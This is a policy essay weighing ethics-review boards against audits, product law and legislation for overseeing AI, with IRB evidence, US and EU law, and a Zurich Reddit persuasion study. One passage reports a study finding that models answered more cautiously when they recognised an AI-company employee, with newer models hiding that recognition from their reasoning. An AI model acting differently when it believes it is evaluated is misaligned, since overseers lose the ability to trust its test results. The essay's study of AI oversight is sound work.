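Schrag (2011) argues in *The case against ethics review in the social sciences* that rules written for medical experiments have spread to researchers who don't conduct them. Schrag describes a researcher who wanted to watch how staff at a computer games company learned their skills. The ethics committee at first insisted on written consent from about 250 workers, every delivery person, and any waitress who served the researcher during a chat with staff. Another researcher wanted to interview failed suicide bombers to learn what leads people to terrorism. A board blocked the work, partly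 because it believed prisoners could not freely consent.

Stories like these are easy to find, and Schrag has collected them for years. He also argues more generally that governments imposed review on medicine after documented abuses, and that the social sciences have no comparable record of abuse. The official responsible for human subjects at the National Science Foundation from 1993 to 2006 never learned of anyone harmed by taking part in anthropological research. In a survey of ethnographers, 8 percent thought the changes their committees recommended would protect the people they studied, and 32 percent thought the changes would hurt those people.

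Schrag admits that social scientists do sometimes cause harm. One sociologist in Chicago shared notes on residents' secret earnings with two powerful neighbours, who used the notes to extort money. Researchers are also not neutral judges of the boards that oversee them. The economist Chris Blattman accepts many of Schneider's points but thinks Schneider "goes much too far" in denying there is good evidence that boards improve research or protect people.

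The 2018 Requirements met some of these objections by exempting more low-risk studies. But Schrag told IRB Advisor's *The Big Chill* (2017) that oversight of social science would still be arbitrary and inconsistent. At Boston University, two-thirds of the new studies in the table were exempt, but the typical exempt study still waited a week for that decision. A week's delay is tolerable, but IFP found a rare-disease study that used only stored samples and took 2.5 years to get approval. When IFP described the study to an independent board, the board said it would almost certainly have been exempt, and that it would have charged $1,105 and taken about seven days to decide.

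AI ethics review could drift in the same way. *AI Regulation*, a law review essay, asks how regulators can keep the scope of their rules from "ballooning". A committee charged with preventing harm to users could start with suicide and dependence and end up editing the wording of menus.

Jordan's risk groups would spare the most harmless systems, but research boards are bad at this kind of sorting, as the 68 hospitals showed. A company that cannot tell which group its product will fall into has to prepare for the strictest review.

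The burden would probably fall most heavily on small developers. Whitney mentions a friend at a large gene-therapy enterprise who has little trouble with boards because they accept the enterprise's standard procedures. He worries instead about researchers with small budgets and unusual ideas. The largest AI companies could afford a department to deal with a deployment board, but a start-up could not.

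### Permission beforehand or punishment afterwards

Hamburger argues that research ethics boards license speech, an objection that would stand even if boards were quick, consistent and concerned only with dangerous studies. In seventeenth-century England, printers needed a licensor's permission to print. The First Amendment to the US Constitution generally forbids the government to license speech or the press in this way. Yet under the rules in force in 2004, a professor needed a board's permission to ask people about their political opinions. The government mostly imposed this requirement by attaching conditions to research money and leaving universities to enforce them, which Hamburger calls a new, soft kind of censorship.

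The American Association of University Professors had already answered that nobody has a right to federal research money without promising to protect the people in the study. Hamburger replies that choosing which projects to fund is different from licensing research across a university, including research the government does not fund. Pacific Standard denies that scrutiny by a board is censorship. Annas doubts that boards are government agencies, since their members work for the institution or come from outside government. But he agrees that universities should not restrain speech in advance, and he would exempt all surveys and interviews with adults.

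This argument is weaker against deployment review, because Hamburger accepts that governments may license conduct and products, including drugs. A companion chatbot sold to two million people is a product, even though its output is language. The argument is stronger when the release is a kind of publication, as when researchers post a system's code for others to study. Sahoo and colleagues avoid much of the problem by exempting inquiry and publication from their proposed veto.

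Schneider would punish researchers who do wrong rather than require all researchers to get permission first. He points out that doctors do not ask a committee before each treatment, and journalists do not ask one before each interview, although both can do serious harm. Society punishes those who do wrong through the courts or professional discipline, and he thinks it could treat researchers the same way.

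Pacific Standard objects that a lawsuit comes too late for someone who has already been hurt. The Astral Codex Ten blogger, a critic of the boards, argues that juries struggle to tell a careful but unlucky researcher from a careless one. Researchers therefore need an accepted standard to point to when things go wrong, and a board's approval currently provides it. With AI, an injured person may have trouble proving even that the product caused the harm. A user who has slowly become dependent on a companion chatbot would have to show that the company's design caused the dependence, rather than the loneliness that led the user to download the chatbot.

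## The case for technical audits and product law instead

Many people who work on AI safety share the critics' doubts about committees but do not want to wait until a product has hurt someone. They want outside testers, auditors and regulators to check AI systems before and after release.

A research ethics board works mostly from documents because the study it reviews has not started. An AI system, however, exists before its release, so testers can check the company's deployment plan against the system itself. They can send a companion chatbot several thousand invented messages about self-harm and count how often it shows a crisis line, or try to sign up as a thirteen-year-old. An ethics committee might ask good questions about the crisis line, but without testers it would have to rely on the company's answers.

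In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supplies. Scrutiny in those areas comes mainly from inspectors and auditors, not ethics committees.

### Checking a company against its own promises

The narrowest kind of audit is a compliance review, in which an outside firm checks whether a company does what it committed to in its own safety framework. A safety framework is a company's policy for keeping the risks of its most capable models to an acceptable level, and it usually focuses on catastrophes such as large cyberattacks or biological weapons. Twelve companies had published one by May 2025, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025).

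The reviewer first has to turn each promise into something an outsider could check. Suppose the company has promised that, after release, it will maintain an accurate safety case, which is the written argument that a model is safe enough. Homewood and colleagues break this promise into yes-or-no questions, such as whether two named employees monitor the safety case and whether staff meet to review it after each release. The reviewer then checks a random sample of these questions. Organisation charts and board minutes show what is supposed to happen. Interviews, internal messages and system logs are better evidence of what actually happens, but they expose more of the company's secrets.

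A compliance review would work well for one part of the companion chatbot's plan, the promise to take the app down if the crisis line fails too often. A reviewer could check whether staff read the weekly sample, counted the failures, and took the app down when the count passed the limit. But the reviewer would not judge whether the limit was adequate, because that would take an adequacy review, which Homewood and colleagues treat separately. A company with a lax framework can therefore pass a compliance review more easily than a company with a strict one.

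The reviews that Homewood and colleagues describe are voluntary, so the company under review decides what happens if it fails. In the minimal version, a company that fails delays nothing, and even in the most thorough version, it delays only certain actions until it complies in key areas.

### Auditing the company and testing the product

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to judge the company as well as check its claims. The auditors would see confidential information and compare the company's practices with regulations and the industry's best practice. They would examine models that only employees use, as well as those on sale. They would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction to AI or encouragement of self-harm. The last category includes the main worries about the companion chatbot, so auditing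 need not be limited to catastrophes.

Brundage and colleagues also propose four levels of assurance, so that readers know how much confidence an audit deserves. At the first level, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the second, they see more confidential material and assess the company as a whole. At the fourth, they could rule out serious deception by the company. Nobody can yet audit at the third or fourth level. For now, auditors depend on the honesty of the companies they audit, just as ethics committees depend on the honesty of the people they review, though auditors can check more of what they are told.

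An independent verification organisation is a licensed outside body that checks whether an AI system meets stated safety or risk criteria. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that each finding should apply only to a particular version of a system, used for a particular purpose by particular people. The same model may draft emails and screen job applicants, and perhaps only the second use needs an outside check. If the companion company replaced the model underneath its app, it would need a new check.

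The organisation would write down its questions and methods before testing, and the company could not choose a friendly auditor. If the company withheld something important, the organisation could report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion. Without this rule, a company could avoid a bad result by hiding the data.

### Conformity checks in the European Union

Product law can make checks compulsory. The EU AI Act of 2024, which phases in its duties over several years, requires the provider of a high-risk system to complete a conformity assessment before putting the system on the market. The Act lists the high-risk uses, which include screening job applicants and grading students. The provider must show that it manages risks, uses suitable data, keeps records, lets humans oversee the system, and meets requirements for accuracy and security.

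For most of the listed uses, the provider does this conformity assessment itself, though it must document the assessment and can face penalties if it breaks the rules. Government-approved outside bodies check some biometric systems, along with AI in products that already need outside certification, such as many medical devices.

A companion chatbot that only exchanges text would probably not count as high-risk. Its maker would have to tell users they are talking to a machine and could not use the harmful manipulative techniques that the Act bans. Neither duty requires anyone outside the company to approve the launch.

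### What American law requires

American states have mostly begun by collecting information. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, lets companies that build the most capable models design their own safety practices, but requires them to disclose the evidence behind those practices. Government bodies can then verify the companies' claims. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) say in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, that the law has already inspired similar ones in New York and Illinois.

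More recent laws and bills concern the outside checkers. The table is based on a summary by Kalkar and colleagues, who use "frontier developer" to mean a company that builds the most capable models.

| Law or bill | Status | What it sets up | Must developers take part? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026 | A state agency designates verification organisations that show expertise, independence and documented methods | No |
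| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted May 2026 | A pilot with up to five approved organisations, which assess AI systems against the state's risk standards | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | Yearly independent audits for catastrophic risk, starting in 2028 | Yes, if they are large frontier developers |
| Federal FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced July 2026, not law | Checks for catastrophic risk every six months by organisations licensed through the Commerce Department | Yes, if they are very large frontier developers |

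California's law gives checkers an official status but does not require companies to hire them. Connecticut gives companies a reason to volunteer, since a company that passes can use the result in its defense if it is sued. Only Illinois will require developers to undergo an audit, and the summary includes no rule that a developer must pass one before releasing a model. The company behind the companion chatbot could ignore all four unless it also built frontier models.

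Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has proposed legislation of its own. Under a draft that leaked in October 2026, the government would act only if evaluators found an imminent risk of catastrophe from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control over a model. Kalkar and colleagues report that the harm would have to be at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes the draft as a variation on the FRONTIER AI Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. He was not sure it was better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law.

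In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. His November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, went further than the leaked draft and outlined a law with compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, and government power to block risky training. A company would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. Like the strongest proposals for deployment review, the plan includes a veto, but government would hold it, and it would apply to training a model rather than selling an app.

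### Evaluators inside the companies

Companies have started to admit evaluators without waiting for these laws. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot in which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed the risk from AI agents that the companies used internally. METR published the results as *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In September, under public and political pressure, Anthropic and OpenAI committed to hosting embedded evaluators, outside testers with access similar to an employee's.

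Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a team from METR had begun work. The company said it wanted to be accountable to the public but could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Evaluators would instead see the evidence and publish their conclusions. EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that the company gave the six evaluators equipment and desks in its offices. Boero reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that the company cannot veto what they publish but can require them to remove certain sensitive information.

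Amodei has promised that Anthropic will not remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law, is still wary. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, she says that redactions would be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors learn more from talking to staff than from a million documents. But he also fears that auditors who go for drinks with the staff on Fridays will find it hard to criticise them. An auditor who keeps away from the staff to stay independent will miss what they know. A research ethics board has less of this problem because its members can review research without being in the laboratory, though university boards have their own ties to the researchers they review.

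Even well-placed testers may not see what customers see. In August 2026 the research group Transluce gave AI models the same tasks while varying who appeared to be asking. The differences were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when they identified the person as an employee of an AI company. The written reasoning of some older models showed that they had recognised the person, but newer models' reasoning no longer does, which makes the problem harder to detect.

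### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In August 2026 Anthropic published a *Risk Report* on the models it had in July. In one section, the company argued for a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. It supported this with separate claims that the models probably lacked a strong ability to do harm unnoticed, that severe undiscovered misalignment was very unlikely to run through all of a model's behaviour, and that if a model did misbehave, safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe in most of the cases the company considered. Anthropic had rated the same risk "very low" in its previous report, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) on the blog ai.rud.is.

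Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, not because Anthropic's training or safeguards had made them safe. They judged that the report fell far short of what anyone would need to rule out misalignment with confidence, and they doubted that the company's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. A simple pass would have hidden these findings, and the last one matters most for future models, which will be more capable.

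Jurkovic and colleagues did this work before the new terms of access applied. They relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. The internal version contained examples Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these examples led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

They also had little power. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it. It did neither, and METR changed only minor wording and some details of method after the company commented. The review came out on 20 October, three months after the date the risk report described, too late to affect decisions Anthropic had already made. A research ethics board with similar doubts about a study could have required changes before the first participant joined.

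METR's criticism can still make a company revise its arguments. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automating AI research. METR then published a second review accounting for the changes it expected Anthropic to make.

In November METR published two more reviews, this time with much wider access. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying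 it could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but the public still had no way to check METR's conclusions, even though METR had better access.

Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, suspects that the science is not yet mature enough to justify talk of "auditing". *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. Companies also do not make standardised claims that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute. If Cotra is right, METR's reviewers were weighing uncertain evidence to reach a best guess, which makes their work more like that of a good committee than an accountant's audit.

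### What a passed test leaves undecided

Suppose, however, that the tests are excellent. Testers establish that the companion chatbot displays the crisis line in 98.5 percent of conversations about self-harm. If 1 percent of its two million users have one such conversation in the first year, the crisis line will fail to appear in about 300 of those 20,000 conversations.

More testing could make the figure of 300 more accurate, but it would not settle whether 300 is few enough. Two people could agree about every test result and still disagree about releasing the app. One might release it because many of these users would otherwise have confided in nobody, while the other might hold it back because three more months of work could halve the failures.

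Tests also do not show who should get the app or who can fairly be exposed to its risks. Lonely adults might gain most from it, while the worst harm might fall on children who get past the age check without their parents' consent. Auditors could measure both effects, but deciding whether it is fair to help the adults if that harms the children takes a moral judgment, of the kind research ethics boards have to make about each study.

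Kalkar and colleagues accept this limit. They treat an evaluator's findings as "evidence, not verdicts", and leave regulators, courts, insurers and buyers to decide what to do about them. That works when a regulator has the power to decide. In the United States, no regulator has that power over the companion chatbot before launch, so the company would be the first to decide how to act on the findings.

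Their main complaint is that lawmakers built the new system around frontier developers and catastrophes. More common harms fall well short of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The 300 missed conversations would not count under Anthropic's draft even if some of them ended in suicide, because the draft covers only weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to examine reliability, accessibility, effects on work, and who benefits and who bears the burdens as well. They work for organisations that evaluate AI, which would gain from a wider remit, but the laws in the table support their complaint.

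Starting with catastrophes is defensible because qualified evaluators are scarce and nobody can sue for compensation after a large enough disaster, whereas courts and consumer-protection agencies can deal with many smaller harms. But this does not show that AI systems need no check for smaller harms before release.

### Leaving the decision to elected bodies

Someone who prefers audits can accept that tests do not settle moral questions and still deny that an ethics committee should settle them. On this view, elected bodies should decide how much risk a product may impose and on whom, because voters can remove a legislature that sets the limit in the wrong place but not a committee that does so. Kalkar and colleagues similarly want lawmakers to define which risks and uses require verification, partly to calm fears that evaluators would impose their own ideology.

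The EU AI Act shows that legislators can make such decisions. They banned some uses, including certain kinds of social scoring, and wrote the list of high-risk uses themselves. A legislature could likewise ban companion chatbots for children under 16, or require the crisis line to appear in 99 percent of relevant conversations. Every company would then face the same rule and know it in advance, unlike the researchers who got different answers from different boards on the same study.

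But legislatures write rules slowly and in general terms. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues write that a government that acts too early may lock in a bad policy, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious risks. A limit for crisis lines would not address dependence, which is harder to measure, or whatever feature the next companion app introduces. Lawmakers tend to cover cases they cannot foresee with words such as "reasonable", which they leave others to apply.

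Congress and the federal agencies did this for research, and left the boards to judge which risks are reasonable. An elected legislature could do the same for AI, so the democratic argument rules out an ethics committee only if it chooses its own principles and answers to nobody. A legislature could instead give the decision to a government agency, as it does with new drugs, and have auditors supply the evidence.

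The public may not mind leaving some of this to experts. Kalkar and colleagues cite a survey by Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, in which 56 percent of Americans would trust "independent subject matter experts" to develop the guardrails for AI. It is unclear whether respondents had engineers or ethicists in mind.

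## Whether review changes or stops anything

Some people who doubt that ethics review would work for AI expect committees to be too strict, while others expect them to rubber-stamp whatever companies submit. Both could be right about the same committee, since it might repeatedly send a plan back over the wording of a form but miss the danger in the plan itself.

Whether research ethics boards rubber-stamp studies depends on what we count. Refusals are the easiest to count, but boards also request changes, some of which make people safer while others only improve the paperwork. The most important measure is how much harm a board prevents, and the evidence on that is the weakest.

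### Boards rarely refuse a study

In the 1969 survey by Barber and colleagues, 34 percent of boards had never modified or rejected a project, according to the National Academies.

Boards became more active after Congress made them compulsory, but they still seldom rejected proposals. *Evaluation of NIH Implementation of Section 491 of the Public Health Service* (Bell, Whiton and Connelly, 1998) collected the earlier figures for the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. A University of Michigan team found that boards rejected about 20 of 2,500 proposals, or 0.8 percent, in a year ending in 1975. A report on boards in 1983 gave a rate of one rejection in 133. Several studies in the 1980s and 1990s also found that rejections were extremely rare.

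A board's refusal rate doesn't count studies that researchers drop after the board objects. The National Academies describe a teaching hospital whose board received 168 new studies in a year and refused none. It postponed 13, mostly because of doubts about the design, the protection of participants or the consent form. Researchers revised nine of these and got approval, but dropped the other four.

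A low refusal rate can also mean there was little to refuse. In a 1987 survey of political science departments, boards had cleared 159 projects without changes and 22 after changes, and had refused none. Most political science carries little risk, so even a careful board might approve nearly all of it.

### Two boards that each refuse ten plans

We can learn little from a board's refusal rate. In an invented example, two universities each have a board that receives 1,000 plans in a year and refuses ten. At each university, researchers think of 60 studies that would seriously harm someone.

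Board A refuses ten of the dangerous plans and approves the other 990 plans without changes. Board B has a reputation for asking hard questions, so researchers abandon 30 of their dangerous ideas and submit safer studies instead. It refuses ten of the 30 dangerous plans it still receives. It also requires changes to 400 plans, which makes another 15 of the dangerous ones safe.

| | Board A | Board B |
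|---|---|---|
| Dangerous ideas | 60 | 60 |
| Abandoned before submission | 0 | 30 |
| Refused | 10 | 10 |
| Made safe by required changes | 0 | 15 |
| Still dangerous when the study starts | 50 | 5 |

Both boards refuse 1 percent of plans, but ten times as many dangerous studies go ahead under Board A. If Board B's reputation were strong enough, researchers would abandon all 60 dangerous ideas and the board would have nothing to refuse. We should therefore expect a refusal rate near zero from an excellent board as well as from a useless one.

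Counting changes would distinguish these two boards, but it would not distinguish Board B from a board that altered 400 plans only by correcting the grammar in their consent forms. To tell those two apart, outside experts could compare the versions of each plan from before and after review, without knowing which was which, and judge which was safer. Someone could also send each board a deliberately dangerous plan and see how it responded.

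Deterrence is harder to measure because boards have no record of ideas that researchers dropped before submitting them. A university could ask its researchers which ideas they had dropped and why, or compare the plans they wrote before and after a new board opened. People forget ideas they abandoned, and other things change when a board opens, but either method would be more informative than counting refusals.

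### What boards ask researchers to change

Boards do request changes. Bell and colleagues report that boards in the Michigan survey modified 55 percent of proposals. The National Academies put the figure at 50 percent, including requests for more information. The boards varied widely, with 14 percent modifying every study and 22 percent modifying no more than a third.

Bell and colleagues also ran their own survey, covering 491 boards that had each done more than ten initial reviews in a year. They asked each researcher about a particular study, and 43 percent said they had modified it because of issues the board raised. The share was 49 percent for studies that went to the full board and 24 percent for those that got expedited review. We would expect this pattern if boards pay more attention to riskier work.

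The boards' own answers suggest that review changes studies even more often. At 73 percent of boards, no more than a quarter of studies passed exactly as submitted. This is hard to reconcile with the 57 percent of researchers who reported no modification. Board staff may have counted small corrections that researchers did not think worth reporting, and the boards' figure counts small and large boards equally. Only 53 percent of the researchers replied to the survey, so their figure could be too high or too low.

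Either figure rules out rubber-stamping in the most literal sense, because a committee that gets two in five researchers to change their plans is not approving every proposal as submitted.

### Better forms or safer studies

Most of the changes concerned paperwork. Among the researchers who had modified their studies, 78 percent changed the consent form, and far fewer changed anything else:

| What researchers changed | Share of those who made changes |
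|---|---|
| Consent form | 78 percent |
| How they obtained consent | 21 percent |
| Privacy or confidentiality | 14 percent |
| Recruitment | 11 percent |
| Scientific design | 6 percent |
| Other areas combined | 27 percent |

Forty-three percent of researchers made changes, and 6 percent of those altered the scientific design, so boards changed the design of fewer than three studies in a hundred. The pattern was similar for multi-site studies written elsewhere. Fifty-four percent of boards required changes to the consent form in at least half of the ones they reviewed, but only 3 percent required changes to the research procedures that often. One researcher told Bell and colleagues that the board had "not made a single useful change".

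Improving a consent form can still be a substantive change. If the psychologist testing a chatbot on lonely adults had left out of the form that the university would keep their conversations, adding this might lead some of them to decline. However, the few studies that compared forms before and after review are discouraging. The Michigan team found no significant difference in average readability or completeness between the original and revised forms. In a 1992 study that Bell and colleagues cite, review improved no form's reading level by more than one school grade, and most potential participants still could not have understood the forms.

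Researchers were more favorable about review as a whole. In the survey by Bell and colleagues, 39 percent said review had strengthened protection for people in their study, though only 6 percent said it had done so considerably. Sixty percent saw no effect, and 1 percent thought it had weakened protection. These are researchers' opinions of their own studies, and nobody checked them against what happened to participants.

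Researchers who had made changes were about one and a half times as likely as the others to say that review had strengthened protection. This implies that perhaps a third of those who changed nothing still said it had. They may just have been polite, or they may have written safer plans because they knew a board would read them, as researchers do under the invented Board B.

There is some support for the second explanation. Bell and colleagues asked researchers what had a high impact on the protection of participants at their institution. Of the researchers, 58 percent said the board's own actions did, 64 percent said the steps researchers took while preparing their plans did, and 63 percent said the general awareness that the regulations create did. Researchers had an obvious reason to rate their own care highly. Board chairs rated the influences differently, and 82 percent of them gave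 a high rating to the board's actions and 51 percent to general awareness.

### Boards that received bad plans on purpose

Jerry Goldman and Martin Katz tested boards more directly in 1982. They sent the same three invented studies to boards at major universities with medical schools, and 22 boards agreed to review them. Each study contained serious ethical problems, a flawed scientific design and an incomplete consent form. According to the National Academies, a substantial number of boards approved the flawed designs. The boards objected fairly consistently to the consent forms but did not consistently identify what was wrong with them.

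These boards knew they were taking part in a study, so they may have been more careful than usual. But Goldman and Katz suspected that review does some good by making researchers think about ethics before they submit a plan. If they were right, a board might miss most of the abuses in the plans it reviews and still keep many others from being proposed.

In 2009, GAO ran an undercover test of three independent, fee-charging boards. It invented a medical device and sent each board a plan for testing it on people. One board approved the plan. That board then agreed to stop reviewing new FDA-regulated studies, and it later closed.

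GAO also registered a fictitious review board with the federal government. Officials said they did not check whether the information in a registration was factual and lacked the staff to do so. They later added a notice to their website that registration is not a sign of competence.

The test showed that a board could approve a device that did not exist, but it did not show how often boards make such mistakes. With one failure in three attempts, the exact 95 percent confidence interval for the failure rate is roughly 1 to 91 percent, and even that range assumes the three boards were a random sample of independent boards. GAO investigated independent boards because people had raised doubts about them, and it did not test university boards for comparison.

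Another way to test review is to examine studies that boards have already approved. In the 1990s, a federal advisory committee on radiation experiments examined documents from 125 studies that government departments had approved and funded. Reviewers gave 14 percent of the studies one of the two worst scores on a five-point scale of ethical concern. All of those studies carried more than minimal risk. Common problems included consent forms that suggested an experimental drug might help participants when this was highly unlikely. The figure may not apply to research in general, because the committee judged the studies from their paperwork and two-thirds of the sample involved radiation, but a board should catch mistakes of this sort.

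Planted plans would test an AI board well because they are inexpensive and put no one at risk. A tester could submit a plan for a companion chatbot whose crisis line appears only when users write in English, although a third of its expected users write in Spanish. The board would fail if it approved the plan without noticing the problem. The tester would need more than three attempts to learn much, though. Even if a board caught the flaw in all 30 planted plans, the 95 percent interval for its success rate would run from 88 to 100 percent.

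### Why nobody knows how much harm boards prevent

In its 2023 report, GAO found that the FDA and OHRP, which oversee the boards, had not assessed how well boards protect people. Official bodies had been recommending this kind of assessment since at least 1998. The agencies inspect boards, but mainly to see whether they follow the regulations, and a board can keep thorough records and still make bad decisions.

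GAO acknowledged that it is difficult to assess how well a board protects people. Nobody has a validated measure. A study's safety also depends on the researchers, their staff, the institution and the sponsor, so the board's contribution is hard to isolate. Federal agencies once considered collecting reports of injuries and other bad medical events in a central database, partly to compare boards. They dropped the idea after many people doubted that data from such different studies would support general conclusions.

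GAO recommended that the government bring together boards, researchers, participants and others to find better measures of the boards' effectiveness. HHS agreed, and OHRP referred the question to its advisory committee, the Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections (SACHRP). In October, SACHRP (2023) recommended more inspections, outside accreditation and training for the short term, but acknowledged that these are only proxies for effectiveness. It also recommended grants for research into better measures.

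The US Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections (SACHRP) thought that the abuses that led to the creation of boards had probably become less common, but that without a randomised trial or something like it, it would be hard to tell how much boards had contributed. It also pointed out that harm to a participant does not prove that review failed, since a board's job is to allow reasonable risks, not to eliminate all risk.

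The Consortium to Advance Effective Research Ethics Oversight, formed in 2018, is developing measures of how well boards work. According to its page at the University of Pennsylvania, the burdens of review are well studied but its benefits are not, partly because it is easier to document a harm that happened than one that a board prevented. There is therefore no estimate of the harm boards prevent to compare with the critics' estimates of deaths from delay.

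A randomised trial of review would be hard to run. Suppose one study in 1,000 would cause a serious avoidable harm without a board, and review would halve that rate. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance, a trial would need roughly 47,000 studies with review and 47,000 without. That total is almost as many as the 491 boards surveyed by Bell and colleagues initially reviewed in a year, which was about 105,000. The trial would also have to leave half its studies unreviewed, which federal law generally forbids.

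The benefit of reviewing AI products could be easier to measure, because a single product may have millions of users. Suppose reviewers tell the maker of the companion chatbot to stop sending automatic messages to people who have been away. The company could stop the messages for a random half of its users and compare how dependent the two groups are on the chatbot three months later. Each trial would measure the effect of one requested change, and a board that repeated such trials would learn which of its demands were worth making. Suicides would still be too rare to compare reliably in most such trials, and a board that thought the messages were dangerous might not want to leave them on for anyone.

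### Stanford's review of AI research

Stanford University has run the closest thing to a working trial of ethics review for AI, although the review covers research proposals, not products. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes its first year. Ordinary research boards often decline to look at AI projects that don't directly involve human subjects, and the university wanted someone to consider the risks to society.

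The Ethics and Society Review has leverage because a large AI institute at Stanford withholds funding until researchers complete the review. Applicants must submit a statement with their proposal that describes the risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world, and explains which design decisions will reduce those risks. The institute first chooses, on merit, the proposals it would like to fund. At least two academics, one from the proposal's field and one with a different background, then read each chosen proposal and its statement. The panel can recommend against funding, but the institute makes the final decision.

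In the first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for small ones. It asked the researchers on all six large projects and ten of the small ones, 39 percent of the total, to respond to its concerns. It also raised at least one new ethical issue in 26 of the 35 small projects. The panel eventually supported every proposal, so counting only refusals would miss these interventions.

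Some of the resulting commitments were substantial. After the panel asked whether schools would use AI tutors to replace teachers, the team building the tutors agreed to design them assuming a teacher would be in the room, and to test them with diverse groups of students. Another team was developing sensors to measure stress at work, which an oppressive employer could use to watch staff. The panel asked for specific design features to reduce this risk. The researchers explained how they would protect the data and promised to discuss the system's privacy features in every paper they published. The panel accepted this, though a promise about future papers would do little to restrain such an employer.

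Bernstein and colleagues then surveyed the researchers on the 35 small projects and got answers from 23 of them. Of those who answered, 58 percent (95 percent confidence interval, 37 to 77 percent) felt that the review had influenced the design of their research. The interval does not account for the 12 projects whose researchers did not reply. If none of those researchers felt any influence, the share would fall below 40 percent.

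Interviews with researchers on 15 projects clarify what "influence" meant. Four interviewees named a specific part of their research that they had changed. One team considered rebuilding its whole project around privacy. Six others were still at an early stage and expected the review to shape their work later. Deterrence may also have played a part. One engineer described spending two hours with colleagues thinking of bad uses for their technology so that the panel would not embarrass them.

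The evaluation had no control group, and nobody had measured the researchers' attitudes before the review. Some applicants had chosen this grant programme because it included an ethics review, so they were probably more receptive than most. Stanford could have learned more by giving the panel's comments to a random half of the applicants at first, then asking outsiders to compare both groups' revised plans. All the researchers in the survey were willing to go through the review again, which suggests the burden was tolerable but is weak evidence that the review made anyone safer.

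By November 2024 the programme had reviewed more than 160 proposals, worth over $67 million in research money, according to Stanford HAI (2024). Bias was an issue in 80 percent of the institute's projects, and deliberate misuse in 61 percent. One team was developing a tool to predict which new chemicals would be toxic, and realised that someone could use it to design poisons. The panel urged the researchers to look for stronger safeguards. They consulted policymakers, companies and other scientists, decided the existing guidance was inadequate, and returned to the panel for more help. The panel then began work on a framework to prevent misuse of AI in biomedicine.

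This is a good example of review leading researchers to take a danger more seriously. But the later figures count the risks people discussed, not the harms they avoided, and do not show how many projects changed in ways that mattered. A company that funds its own product would also not face the pressure that made Stanford's researchers take part.

### The Reddit experiment

An ethics committee at the University of Zurich foresaw a problem with a study but had no power to stop it. The researchers wanted to test whether AI could change people's minds in real arguments. Over several months in 2024 and 2025, they used AI to write more than 1,700 comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The other users did not know they were arguing with AI. Some comments were written as invented characters, including a rape survivor and a Black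 man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. For some replies, the researchers also used AI to infer personal details, such as a user's age, sex and political views, from earlier posts.

The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments. Its moderators learned of the experiment from the researchers only afterwards, and made it public in April 2025.

The university then explained that a faculty ethics committee had assessed the project a year earlier. The committee had called the study exceptionally challenging and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. This advice had no legal force, and the researchers went ahead without telling users or following the forum's rules. The moderators also said that the researchers had switched to personalised arguments without going back to the committee.

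After the public outcry, the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and the team decided not to publish its results. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action. The committee said it would review such studies more strictly and have researchers coordinate with online communities beforehand. None of these steps could protect the people who had already confided in or argued with invented characters.

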